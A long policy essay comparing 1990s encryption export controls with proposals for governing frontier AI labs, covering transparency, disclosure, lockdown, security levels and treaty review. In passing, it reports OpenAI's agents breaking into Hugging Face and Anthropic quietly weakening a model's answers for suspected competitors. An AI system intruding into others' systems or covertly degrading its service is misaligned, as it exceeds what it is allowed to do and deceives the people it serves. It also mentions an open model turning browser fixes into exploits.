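In 1996, Congress began to consider bills to loosen the rules. The same year, a National Research Council panel of 16 experts, 13 of whom received security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The Commerce Department also took over most licensing from the State Department, but this changed less than it appeared to because State's licensing staff moved with the work. In 1998, the administration persuaded the other members of an international export control group to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But cooperation in Europe collapsed after reports that an American-led surveillance network might be spying on European businesses.

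By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would rewrite the rules itself, which kept Congress from taking control of them. From 14 January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any strength. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still faced restrictions. In July the administration dropped the licence requirement for the European Union and several other countries. Companies still had to submit products for a one-time technical review but could start exporting immediately. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but dropped the idea within weeks for lack of support.

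Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal mainly to the internet, which created enormous demand for encryption and made information harder to contain. They also emphasise open-source software, because if an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers who had its source code could add it. The export rules also hurt the government as a customer. The military wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but the rules discouraged strong encryption, so that software was not secure enough. Several of these pressures grew at once, so we cannot tell from the history which was decisive. Bernstein's lawsuit may have helped, since new rules let the government avoid a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

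In Diffie and Landau's view, the controls held back the spread of encryption for about 40 of the 50 years in which the government used them. Outsiders cannot measure how much intelligence the United States lost after it relaxed the controls, so the case does not show that openness was harmless.

### The same conditions at a frontier lab

The NSA's voluntary review depended on cryptographers wanting to publish, which they did because their careers required it. A lab that intends to keep a training method secret has no reason to write it up for outsiders. A similar scheme for AI would collect the proofs and safety papers that labs already share, but not the training methods they keep secret. It would suit universities and open-weight developers better.

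Labs want to sell their models, and the testing framework of June 2026 relies on this by offering officials a preview before release. Xerox likewise showed Merkle's paper to the government because it wanted an export licence. A pre-release preview does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

Foreign alternatives weaken controls in both fields, but less so in AI. A sound cipher from Europe protected a message as well as an American one, so an export ban achieved little once the foreign version existed. An open-weight Chinese model that trails the American leaders by four months is a poorer substitute. If a few months' lead matters militarily, a control that only delays a rival may still be worth having. The encryption dispute offers little guidance on this, because users needed a cipher that was strong enough and had less reason to want the best one.

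Commercial pressure is also likely to work differently for frontier labs. Software companies fought the export rules because they wanted to sell encryption abroad. Frontier labs sell access to their models and don't much want to export the weights or training methods, so controls on these would cost them few sales. A control on access threatens their revenue directly. The Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic and withdrew it 18 days later. The 2025 rule on chips and closed weights fits this pattern, since much of the public opposition came from chipmakers, who wanted to sell the controlled product abroad.

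The largest practical difference is that training a frontier model requires equipment that is hard to hide. Zimmermann could write his program on an ordinary computer, and officials had no way of knowing who else was doing the same, whereas frontier training takes a data centre full of specialised chips. Diffie and Landau observed that encryption policy relied on software coming from an identifiable, accountable manufacturer, and failed when loose groups of programmers around the world began producing it. Closed frontier models still come from such manufacturers, which is partly why a single letter to Anthropic could take two of them offline.

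In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) doubt that computing power is a reliable basis for control. They argue that the amount used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that others have reproduced the abilities of large models with much less. Their objections are stronger against a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ operations than against using data centres to find out who is training the largest models, because developers at the frontier still need enormous computing power even if imitators later need less.

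Visible data centres give the government an advantage it never had over encryption, so the failure of the 1990s rules is weak evidence that it could not control frontier training. But the advantage does not extend to model weights, because anyone who steals them can run them on far less hardware than it took to train them. It also does not extend to algorithmic insights, which one person can let out. Merkle's paper got out because one of the few colleagues who had a copy disagreed with keeping it secret.

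## Proposed new terms, from open research to national secrecy

New terms for frontier AI labs have to account for leaks like the one that released Merkle's paper. Some writers propose publishing the labs' methods, so that little remains to leak, and guarding only the weights. Others propose restricting the methods to vetted people in sealed buildings. More modest plans would make the labs report on their risks, or fund open frontier research at universities.

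The proposals differ sharply over who may learn the San Francisco researcher's method for halving the computation needed for training.

### Public methods, secret weights

*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from the AI Futures Project, makes the most open proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until 2040. The plan assumes that the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI together and inspect each other's data centres. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency".

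Under the second principle, the public could see nearly everything that a lab's researchers see, including algorithms, code and experiments. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers who trained them. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers. They would accept any request but release only verified answers from approved models, so the weights would stay inside. Training and experiments would take place in separate R&D data centres. Companies would still own and run these sites, but several would share a campus where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the machines log all activity.

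The logs at an R&D data centre go into two internal databases. One holds the weights, some of the training data and some of the training settings, and nobody can look inside it. The other holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People outside the campus can't search it directly, but they can ask for something in it or pay an AI system to write a report on it. Whatever leaves the site appears in a public record. Outsiders can also buy computing time on the campus and run their own experiments on half-trained models.

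The plan caps all outgoing information at about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. That is plenty for text but little for a large model's weights. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to extract it. The cap would only slow the theft, but the site also copies everything it sends out to a free public database, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else the whole time.

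The San Francisco researcher's method would become public almost at once, and competitors in both countries could use it if regulators allowed. The two governments would decide which capabilities and methods were acceptable. Her employer would keep its data centres and its income from customers, but lose the advantage it now gets from keeping its methods secret.

In return, the lab would face somewhat less pressure to race its competitors. The proposal's example is models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps safety, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable reasoning in case a competitor develops it first. If competitors could immediately copy the result, a company would have much less reason to try.

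The main argument given for openness is that it would improve regulation. Officials who want advice on a lab's newest methods now have to ask its employees, who have an obvious interest in the answer. Outside evaluators know more than the public but can't freely discuss what they know. When METR first placed an evaluator inside a lab, he spent three weeks there and couldn't tell even his own manager how the work was going. If methods were public, academics and competitors could check a company's safety claims against the same evidence the company used. The public could also see whether a company had secretly trained a model to favour its owners or a government.

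### What the leak estimates rest on

The paper compares total transparency with two more secretive designs. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secure perimeter but go home at night, and the public gets redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", they stay on site and can't send any information out. The paper's guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security.

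They are not security experts, and they call these figures very rough and say they would welcome forecasts from people who are. The guesses depend partly on what algorithmic progress consists of. A researcher can describe a new model design in a few pages, and other groups can then use it. A huge library of training exercises is much harder to move, as is software tuned to one company's chips. Some of the training data would also stay in the sealed database. These limits explain why the figure for total transparency is well below 100 percent.

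The guesses also depend on how much information people carry out with them. The authors expect researchers who come and go to be the main source of leaks under the filtered design, because they can memorise many of the ideas. Confining the researchers would cut the leaks sharply, but the authors think protecting algorithms from the most capable states would still be extremely difficult.

The figures don't include timing, so a method that leaks after two years counts the same as one that leaks in a week. The paper acknowledges that forecasts should include it. Timing matters a great deal in a field where a lead may last only a few months.

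The gap between the first two figures matters more than either figure alone. If the estimates are right, moving from filtered to total transparency adds only 20 percentage points of leakage, which may be acceptable in return for public scrutiny. But if researchers who went home each night leaked only 20 percent of progress, the same move would more than triple the leakage.

Leaks would mainly help secret projects, since everyone with a legal data centre could use the published methods. A secret project would need chips that inspectors had missed. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The San Francisco researcher's method would double what the remaining 1.5 percent could do. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's staff write that they had different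 intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

In an online discussion of the plan, one reader argued that free publication would eventually reveal an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, backed by criminal penalties. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though it would consider them if they had enough political support. It would rely mainly on regulators to stop companies from developing such algorithms at all. According to another commenter, one of the plan's authors has conceded that slowing research would depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency.

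The plan would therefore fail if the regulators were slow. A third participant imagined an American agency of 200 people that hears early about a risky technique from India. Other companies copy the technique while the agency is still talking to India's regulators, and about two more months pass before the agency asks the president to act. The participant doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half.

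Another objection is that people could use newly published methods to improve open-weight models they had already downloaded, which is a serious problem for a plan that relies on guarding weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that techniques applied after the main training are often cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model. A government that starts with secrecy can also relax it later, but it cannot undo publication.

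The authors acknowledge two more weaknesses. Companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. The leading labs and much of the executive branch would probably oppose the plan, because it would take away the labs' most valuable secrets and give China access to them.

### Disclosure by statute

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made a milder proposal that would need no treaty and would let the labs keep their methods. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research. The institute replied in August with 23 recommendations. It found the case for slowing research uncertain, so it looked for measures that would have few downsides or bring other benefits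 even if the danger turned out to be small.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the labs to voluntarily share information, including general findings about what drives AI progress, how well models can do AI research, and how far each company has automated its own research. OpenAI did this kind of voluntary sharing in 2020, when it published details of how it had trained GPT-3. The law would require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks of automated research, any incidents, and the documents describing the values they train their models to follow. Congress would also protect whistleblowers.

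Two bills show what such duties might look like. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require a developer to explain publicly how it considers risk assessments before using a model internally. It would also require the developer to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate advanced AI research. Both bills cover models that a company never releases, which the voluntary testing framework of June 2026 can miss.

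Under these rules, the San Francisco lab wouldn't have to explain its method to anyone, but it might have to tell the Commerce Department about the dangers of a model it trained with the method, even if only its own staff used that model. The weights would stay secret too. The institute wants defense and intelligence agencies to help write guidelines for protecting weights, and to test them in a government facility. It would also raise CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, up from the $10 million it has been getting, so that the government has more people who can understand the labs' reports.

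Labs would give up relatively little, but under the voluntary part they would still share information that competitors or China might use. Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry-wide technical figures. They think the public interest in knowing what a company has automated outweighs that company's commercial concerns. They accept that labs may need to keep some recent breakthroughs private.

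The first part of this reply is hard to reconcile with how labs behave, because they would have little reason to guard figures that all their competitors knew. OpenAI's release of its pretraining measurements in November shows that a lab will sometimes disclose such information voluntarily, but one release doesn't establish the industry norm that the institute wants.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, makes a different objection to a similar transparency proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A company can publish excellent safety reports and still lose its weights to Chinese intelligence. To address this, the institute proposes combining disclosure with better protection of weights and more intelligence work against foreign threats to the labs. But the disclosure rules also have a weakness, because the company writes the risk summary. If it has misunderstood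 its model, officials who can't examine the training method may not notice.

### A publicly funded frontier

Neither of these plans changes who pays for frontier research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a "research commons", a large open competitor to the private labs. It would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing, the best available models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would all contribute. He wrote the essay in 2026, the day after a meeting of academic and industry researchers who had resolved to build something of this kind.

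Konwinski compares the commons to the early internet, whose designers chose open protocols when telephone and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks. The open protocols let people create businesses on the internet without asking permission. His example of the alternative is a policy that let Anthropic quietly weaken a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but he objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

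Cost is the main obstacle. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and doesn't estimate the cost of the whole commons. A single $2 billion model would cost ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, or more than 20 years of CAISI's proposed budget. The commons would also have to keep training new models, because a frontier model soon falls behind.

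Konwinski concedes that the commons won't match the budgets of the largest labs, but he thinks scarcity could push its researchers towards new designs and safety techniques that the labs overlook. Some evidence supports him. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, can provide. Many university departments could afford that. But the paper also cites evidence that several of the most consequential innovations work differently at large scale, so researchers can't judge them properly in small experiments. A modest commons could probably generate many good ideas but would struggle to identify which ones matter at the frontier.

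A second worry is that wider access to frontier systems would help people who want to misuse them. Konwinski takes this danger seriously but replies that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge mistakes. This is a good argument for letting more researchers study a model's flaws. It is a less convincing argument for widening access to a model that can find software vulnerabilities, because attackers might exploit them before anyone fixed them.

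NSDD-189 would apply directly to any part of the commons that did fundamental research on federal grants. If a professor there discovered the method that halves training costs, she could publish it and explain it to foreign colleagues, unless the agency had classified the project. The weights of any model the commons trained would be harder to deal with. Export rules would not apply to them once they were posted online, and someone would have to decide in advance whether a capable model was safe to release. Konwinski doesn't say who should decide.

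The private labs would have no obligations to the commons. They could still keep their own methods secret, use whatever the commons published, and recruit the people it trained.

### Locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that labs should protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. He considered the secrets more urgent because a lab develops the methods for its most powerful models years before it has those models' weights. He estimated that stealing these methods could help a foreign rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

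Aschenbrenner's measures would make a lab resemble a nuclear weapons laboratory. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. All researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from several people. He thought labs could do this only with the government's help, because a company can't vet its staff as intrusively as a government can or threaten to imprison them for leaks. He wanted the same protection for the computers that run finished models, though it is hard to see how a company could sell online access to a model on an isolated network.

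The San Francisco researcher could discuss her method only with colleagues who needed it for their work. Aschenbrenner thought perhaps dozens of people at a lab need the details of a breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour.

Critics said such security would slow American labs too much. He replied that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt a single lab that accepted it alone, but the country would gain if every lab did. The United States would then keep 90 percent of its progress as an advantage over China, instead of losing all of it to theft.

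His comparison assumes that everything leaks from an open lab and nothing from a closed one. The AI Futures Project's guesses allow a less extreme comparison. If open labs discovered 100 equally valuable methods and 67 percent leaked, a secret foreign project would lack 33 of them. Sealed labs working 10 percent more slowly would discover 90, and with 14 percent leakage the foreign project would lack about 77. Even if security halved the pace of research, the foreign project would lack 43. On these numbers, secrecy preserves a larger lead than openness, so the argument for total transparency has to rest on its benefits for regulation and safety.

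The calculation leaves out what the rival discovers for itself. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that labs able to keep their secrets would pull far ahead of open models. By September 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could independent discovery, published research or distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute part of DeepSeek's success to algorithmic innovations. A lockdown protects less when a rival can discover more for itself or copy more from public sources.

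*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes a more aggressive version of the same idea. It recommends a new data centre designed for security from the start, along with counterintelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. It argues that nobody can redesign chips and buildings quickly once a threat becomes obvious.

Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would reserve the strictest measures for the most dangerous models. Low-risk models would face almost no regulation. Developers of medium-risk models would have to publish safety information, while the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and novel algorithms. A new classification system would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A White House task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and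 security officials would set the boundaries. The labs would get federal money for security, which Arnold describes as co-investment.

Arnold expects political resistance to this much regulation. He answers that his plan leaves most AI development alone, and that the country already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. His tiers would be difficult to apply to training methods, because the tiers depend on a model's abilities, such as strategic planning, which testers can measure only after a lab has trained the model. By then, dozens of people may have known the method for months, and some may have left for other companies. Congress would have to create the new classification system, and the First Amendment would limit its power to stop people from publishing.

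### RAND's security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of what it would take to protect methods. They ask what a lab would have to do to protect an insight from a particular kind of attacker, but take no position on which insights should be secret. They consulted 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 ways an insight could leak.

The experts thought even less capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses. An employee might give away an important idea in a casual conversation, at a conference or on an overheard phone call. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on, and the authors cite the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer as an example.

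They define five security levels for insights, which match the five levels in an earlier RAND report on weights:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist of basic security and good industry practice, with little burden on staff.
- Level 3 adds formal rules for labelling sensitive information, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, divided computer networks and checks on suppliers.
- Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

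The authors think frontier labs could begin work on the first three levels immediately while remaining recognisable companies. The top two would probably change how a lab operates, and some measures might be impossible without government help. Every level above the first relies mainly on dividing up information so that fewer people know a whole method.

This principle hinders science, since a researcher can't correct or improve work she isn't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that high security would hurt productivity, and that protecting insights would hurt it more than protecting weights, because restrictions on insights affect ordinary conversation. They leave each organisation to decide whether the protection is worth it. That is reasonable for a technical guide, but it means the levels can't settle the dispute between Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project. A lab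 could also choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### Review before the work begins

The most restrictive proposals would stop some research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size that would have triggered the 2025 export rule on closed weights. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Countries would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help someone evade the treaty.

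Scher has since examined how governments could check compliance with the research restrictions. He lists 28 methods, ranging from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. Several would apply to known AI companies, and together they form a system of review:

1. A company registers its research plan, and officials check whether the treaty allows the work.
2. During the project, resident auditors watch the company, and an AI system screens its code for forbidden research.
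3. The company submits its results before publication, and officials confirm that they contain nothing forbidden.

American law has precedents for parts of this system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and hospitals have to get approval before starting clinical trials. The system's last step resembles the review of cryptography papers that the NSA began in 1981, except that the NSA's review was voluntary.

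The first step matters most for a closed lab, because a review of papers can't catch a method the lab never intends to publish. Registration would also let the government make a decision before the work starts, as a grant application does, whether or not the company wanted public money.

Officials would probably reject the San Francisco researcher's project at this stage, because a cheaper training method advances frontier AI. Many other projects would be harder to judge. Scher acknowledges that it is hard to predict where research will lead, and he deliberately leaves open which subjects a treaty should restrict. Until someone decides that, researchers can't know what they may work on.

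Small secret projects are the greatest threat to the system. Eight H100 chips are enough for much useful research, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster. But he argues that researchers often need much larger machines to confirm that an idea works, and that inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods whenever someone used those machines. He also offers a speculative estimate that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. The problem may get worse as AI systems take over more of the research, because software is easier to hide than a team of scientists.

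Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. Labs could still sell access to existing models but couldn't build better ones. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be far more dangerous and could even cause human extinction. If that risk is small, labs and governments have little reason to join the agreement.

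### The proposals against the old assumptions

The table shows how each proposal would deal with the Cold War bargain's three assumptions, which concerned public funding, publication and a bright line.

| Proposal | Who pays for the research | What researchers publish | Where the line lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency (AI Futures Project) | Companies | Nearly all methods, but not weights | Clear for publication; governments decide which methods companies may develop |
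| Statutory disclosure (Fist and colleagues) | Companies | Risk practices and model values by law; scientific findings by choice | Fairly clear, because a statute lists what companies must report |
| Research commons (Konwinski) | Governments, philanthropists and companies | Most research; the treatment of weights is undecided | As in NSDD-189 for work on federal grants |
| Full lockdown (Situational Awareness) | Mainly companies, with government help on security | Very little frontier work | Clear, because nearly all frontier work is secret |
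| Tiered secrecy (Arnold) | Companies, with federal money for security | Depends on the model's risk | A task force would have to draw it |
| Registration and review (Scher) | Companies | Whatever officials approve | Not yet defined |

Konwinski's commons comes closest to meeting all three assumptions, but only for researchers who join it. The other proposals accept private funding and need a different source of authority over the labs. Fist and colleagues rely on Congress, while the AI Futures Project and Scher rely on an agreement with China. The proposals by Aschenbrenner and Arnold would need the labs' cooperation or new laws.

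The easiest rules to follow are the extreme ones, which make nearly all methods public or all of them secret. Arnold's plan is more selective than either, which makes it less harmful but requires officials to judge each model. The Corson panel's gray areas raised the same problem.

The proposals disagree much less about weights. The AI Futures Project would publish almost everything else but wants the strongest possible protection for weights, and the Institute for Progress, Aschenbrenner and Arnold also want better security for them. So a lab could raise the protection of its weights to RAND's level 4 now, without first deciding whether its training methods should be public, though it might need the government's help.

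## The case that no comparable settlement can be reached

A lab can improve its security on its own, but most of the other proposals require the government and the labs to agree on terms and then keep them. There are good reasons to doubt they can. No known writer makes the full case that nothing like the 1985 settlement is now possible. Several accept parts of it, but they generally go on to recommend shared standards or negotiated guarantees.

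### What would count as comparable

A comparable settlement would need a public default rule, so that people could tell without asking an official whether they may publish or share their work. The government would need one known instrument for making exceptions, as it has in classification for federally funded research. Both sides' obligations would also need to outlast the administration that agreed to them.

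These tests concern the form of a settlement, so a settlement that covered only finished models could still pass. They shouldn't set a higher standard than the 1985 policy met. That policy, NSDD-189, had a public default and a named instrument, despite its exception for statutes. It was only a directive, and any of Reagan's six successors could have revoked it, though none did.

### Who would speak for openness

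In 1982 openness had organised defenders. The preface to the Corson Report, published by the National Academies, warned that the government and the universities would both lose a great deal without a workable policy. Some panel members had worked in both government and universities, including Richard Atkinson, who had directed the National Science Foundation before he became chancellor of the University of California, San Diego. Universities still lobby effectively. *Washington Update* (2026), from the public university association APLU, reports that the association and its members kept research security provisions they opposed, including the SAFE Research Act, out of the defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025.

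In a bargain over frontier AI, a lab wants protection from theft and freedom to sell its models, while officials want to see models early and keep them from adversaries. Both sides can get what they want in private, without anyone publishing a training method. The people who would gain most from publication, such as academics and small developers, have no part in the deal.

This argument is a reconstruction, though RUSI comes close to it in complaining that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use frontier models. RUSI adds that giving the government early access can bring a lab a commercial advantage, which is a further reason for the lab to accept terms the public can't see.

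Openness does have advocates in AI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open-weight Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight developers also have some leverage, because they can publish without anyone's permission.

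Congress could also speak for the public. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But that coalition wants openness about risks, and hardly anyone with power over the leading labs is asking them to publish their training methods. The argument that no comparable settlement can be reached therefore largely holds for methods.

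### Separating research from products

NSDD-189 distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development, production and product use. At a frontier lab, a researcher's new training method could go into the next commercial model within weeks. If research and development are the same work, a rule can't free one and restrict the other. George Davida made a similar objection in 1981 to the NSA's review of cryptography papers. No one is known to have used this argument to rule out a settlement with frontier labs.

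Ordinary, useful open work can also be misused very soon after it is published. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an example from October 2026. Researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

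However, NSDD-189 defines fundamental research by whether scientists ordinarily publish the results, not by how close the work is to a product. A result can qualify even if a company uses it the next day. Current bills avoid the problem by instead defining which companies and harms they cover. A House discussion draft released in June applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft treated a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack.

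The draft has a fairly clear test for who must report, since a company can easily tell whether its revenue exceeds $500 million, but that test doesn't determine whether a researcher may publish. It would also be difficult to set a clear boundary around AI systems that help build their successors, since such a system is both a product and a research tool.

### A mobile workforce

In the encryption dispute, knowledge spread despite the export rules. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the movement of AI experts could likewise make controls largely ineffective over time, as experts go wherever the pay and the computers are best. They cite Stanford's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. If researchers increasingly work elsewhere, American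 rules will reach fewer of them.

Labs can't prevent their employees from talking, and even the AI Futures Project's rough estimates for sealed laboratories include some leakage. But this is an objection only to a settlement that tries to keep methods secret. NSDD-189 let foreign students and visitors learn unclassified results and carry them home. Unavoidable leakage is therefore a reason to adopt a similar default of openness for AI methods.

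A departing researcher also needs enough computing power to use what she knows. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of frontier computing power. A researcher can't memorise a model's weights, but she may take a valuable method with her. If she leaves San Francisco for a small country, she may find too few chips there to exploit it, although she would have less trouble in Beijing.

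Officials who regard methods as the most valuable secret would not accept openness as the default merely because secrecy is difficult. They could reply that even an imperfect barrier delays rivals. Whether a delay of a few months justifies the restrictions depends on how fast models change and how soon rivals catch up.

### Release dates and rule-making

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says that governance lags behind AI capabilities, particularly on open-weight releases. Release dates collected by Epoch AI illustrate the gap.

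| Series | Period | Later versions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 7 August 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 5 | 52 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 | 22 May 2025 to 16 April 2026 | 4 | 82 days |

An ordinary federal rule takes seven or eight months to issue after an agency has drafted it. If an agency had finished drafting a rule on the day GPT-5 came out, it would have issued the rule in March or April 2026. By then OpenAI had released four newer versions, including one specialised for coding.

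Congress has been slower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their discussion draft on 4 June. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most powerful models, separately on 23 July. By mid-September neither it nor any of the 11 had reached the House floor, and Obernolte told an industry conference that the process was "frustratingly slow".

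The elections of 3 November then changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By 1 December, six months after the first draft, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

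These delays matter most for rules that name a model or a technical threshold. NSDD-189 names no scientific field, which is partly why one paragraph could survive the arrival of the internet and modern AI. A law can similarly define duties by the harm a model might cause and leave the tests to an agency. The June draft required an outside audit every six months. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release three models between audits, but the draft also required companies to publish a risk assessment before each release.

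Its disclosure and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would let legislators drop obsolete rules, but it would also weaken the promise. A law passed in early 2027 would lapse in early 2030, only a year into the next presidential term.

The government can sometimes act quickly. Its June export order against Anthropic took effect within hours, and it lifted the order after 18 days. But the existing powers that let officials move this fast are also the least predictable. A settlement would have to let the government intervene quickly under standards that companies knew beforehand.

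### How long an American lead lasts

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to the encryption software of the 1990s, which people could copy and share at almost no cost. If foreign developers release similarly capable models within months, controls on American labs may burden them without doing much to keep the technology from others. The labs may also refuse duties that their competitors can ignore.

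The figure most relevant to this argument is Epoch's estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by an average of four months. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which no existing model scored significantly higher. The lag is the time since that date. An earlier Epoch analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

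The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated every model's score. It treated an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so one that lost in 94 of 100 would still qualify. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag would be six months.

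Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the difference. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, already five months old by then, had scored 153.5, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

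Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, though it warned that running open models through outside providers can make them look worse than they are. The estimate also leaves out models that the closed labs have never released. The lag behind a lab's best internal model is therefore probably longer than four months, perhaps much longer.

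The index is an average, so it may not describe the abilities that worry security officials most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI cautioned that the result doesn't cover other abilities or predict whether open models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October Epoch AI put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months.

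A model that is only a short time behind the best can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. In 41 exercises on attacking a browser component, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best closed models did so in about 20. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

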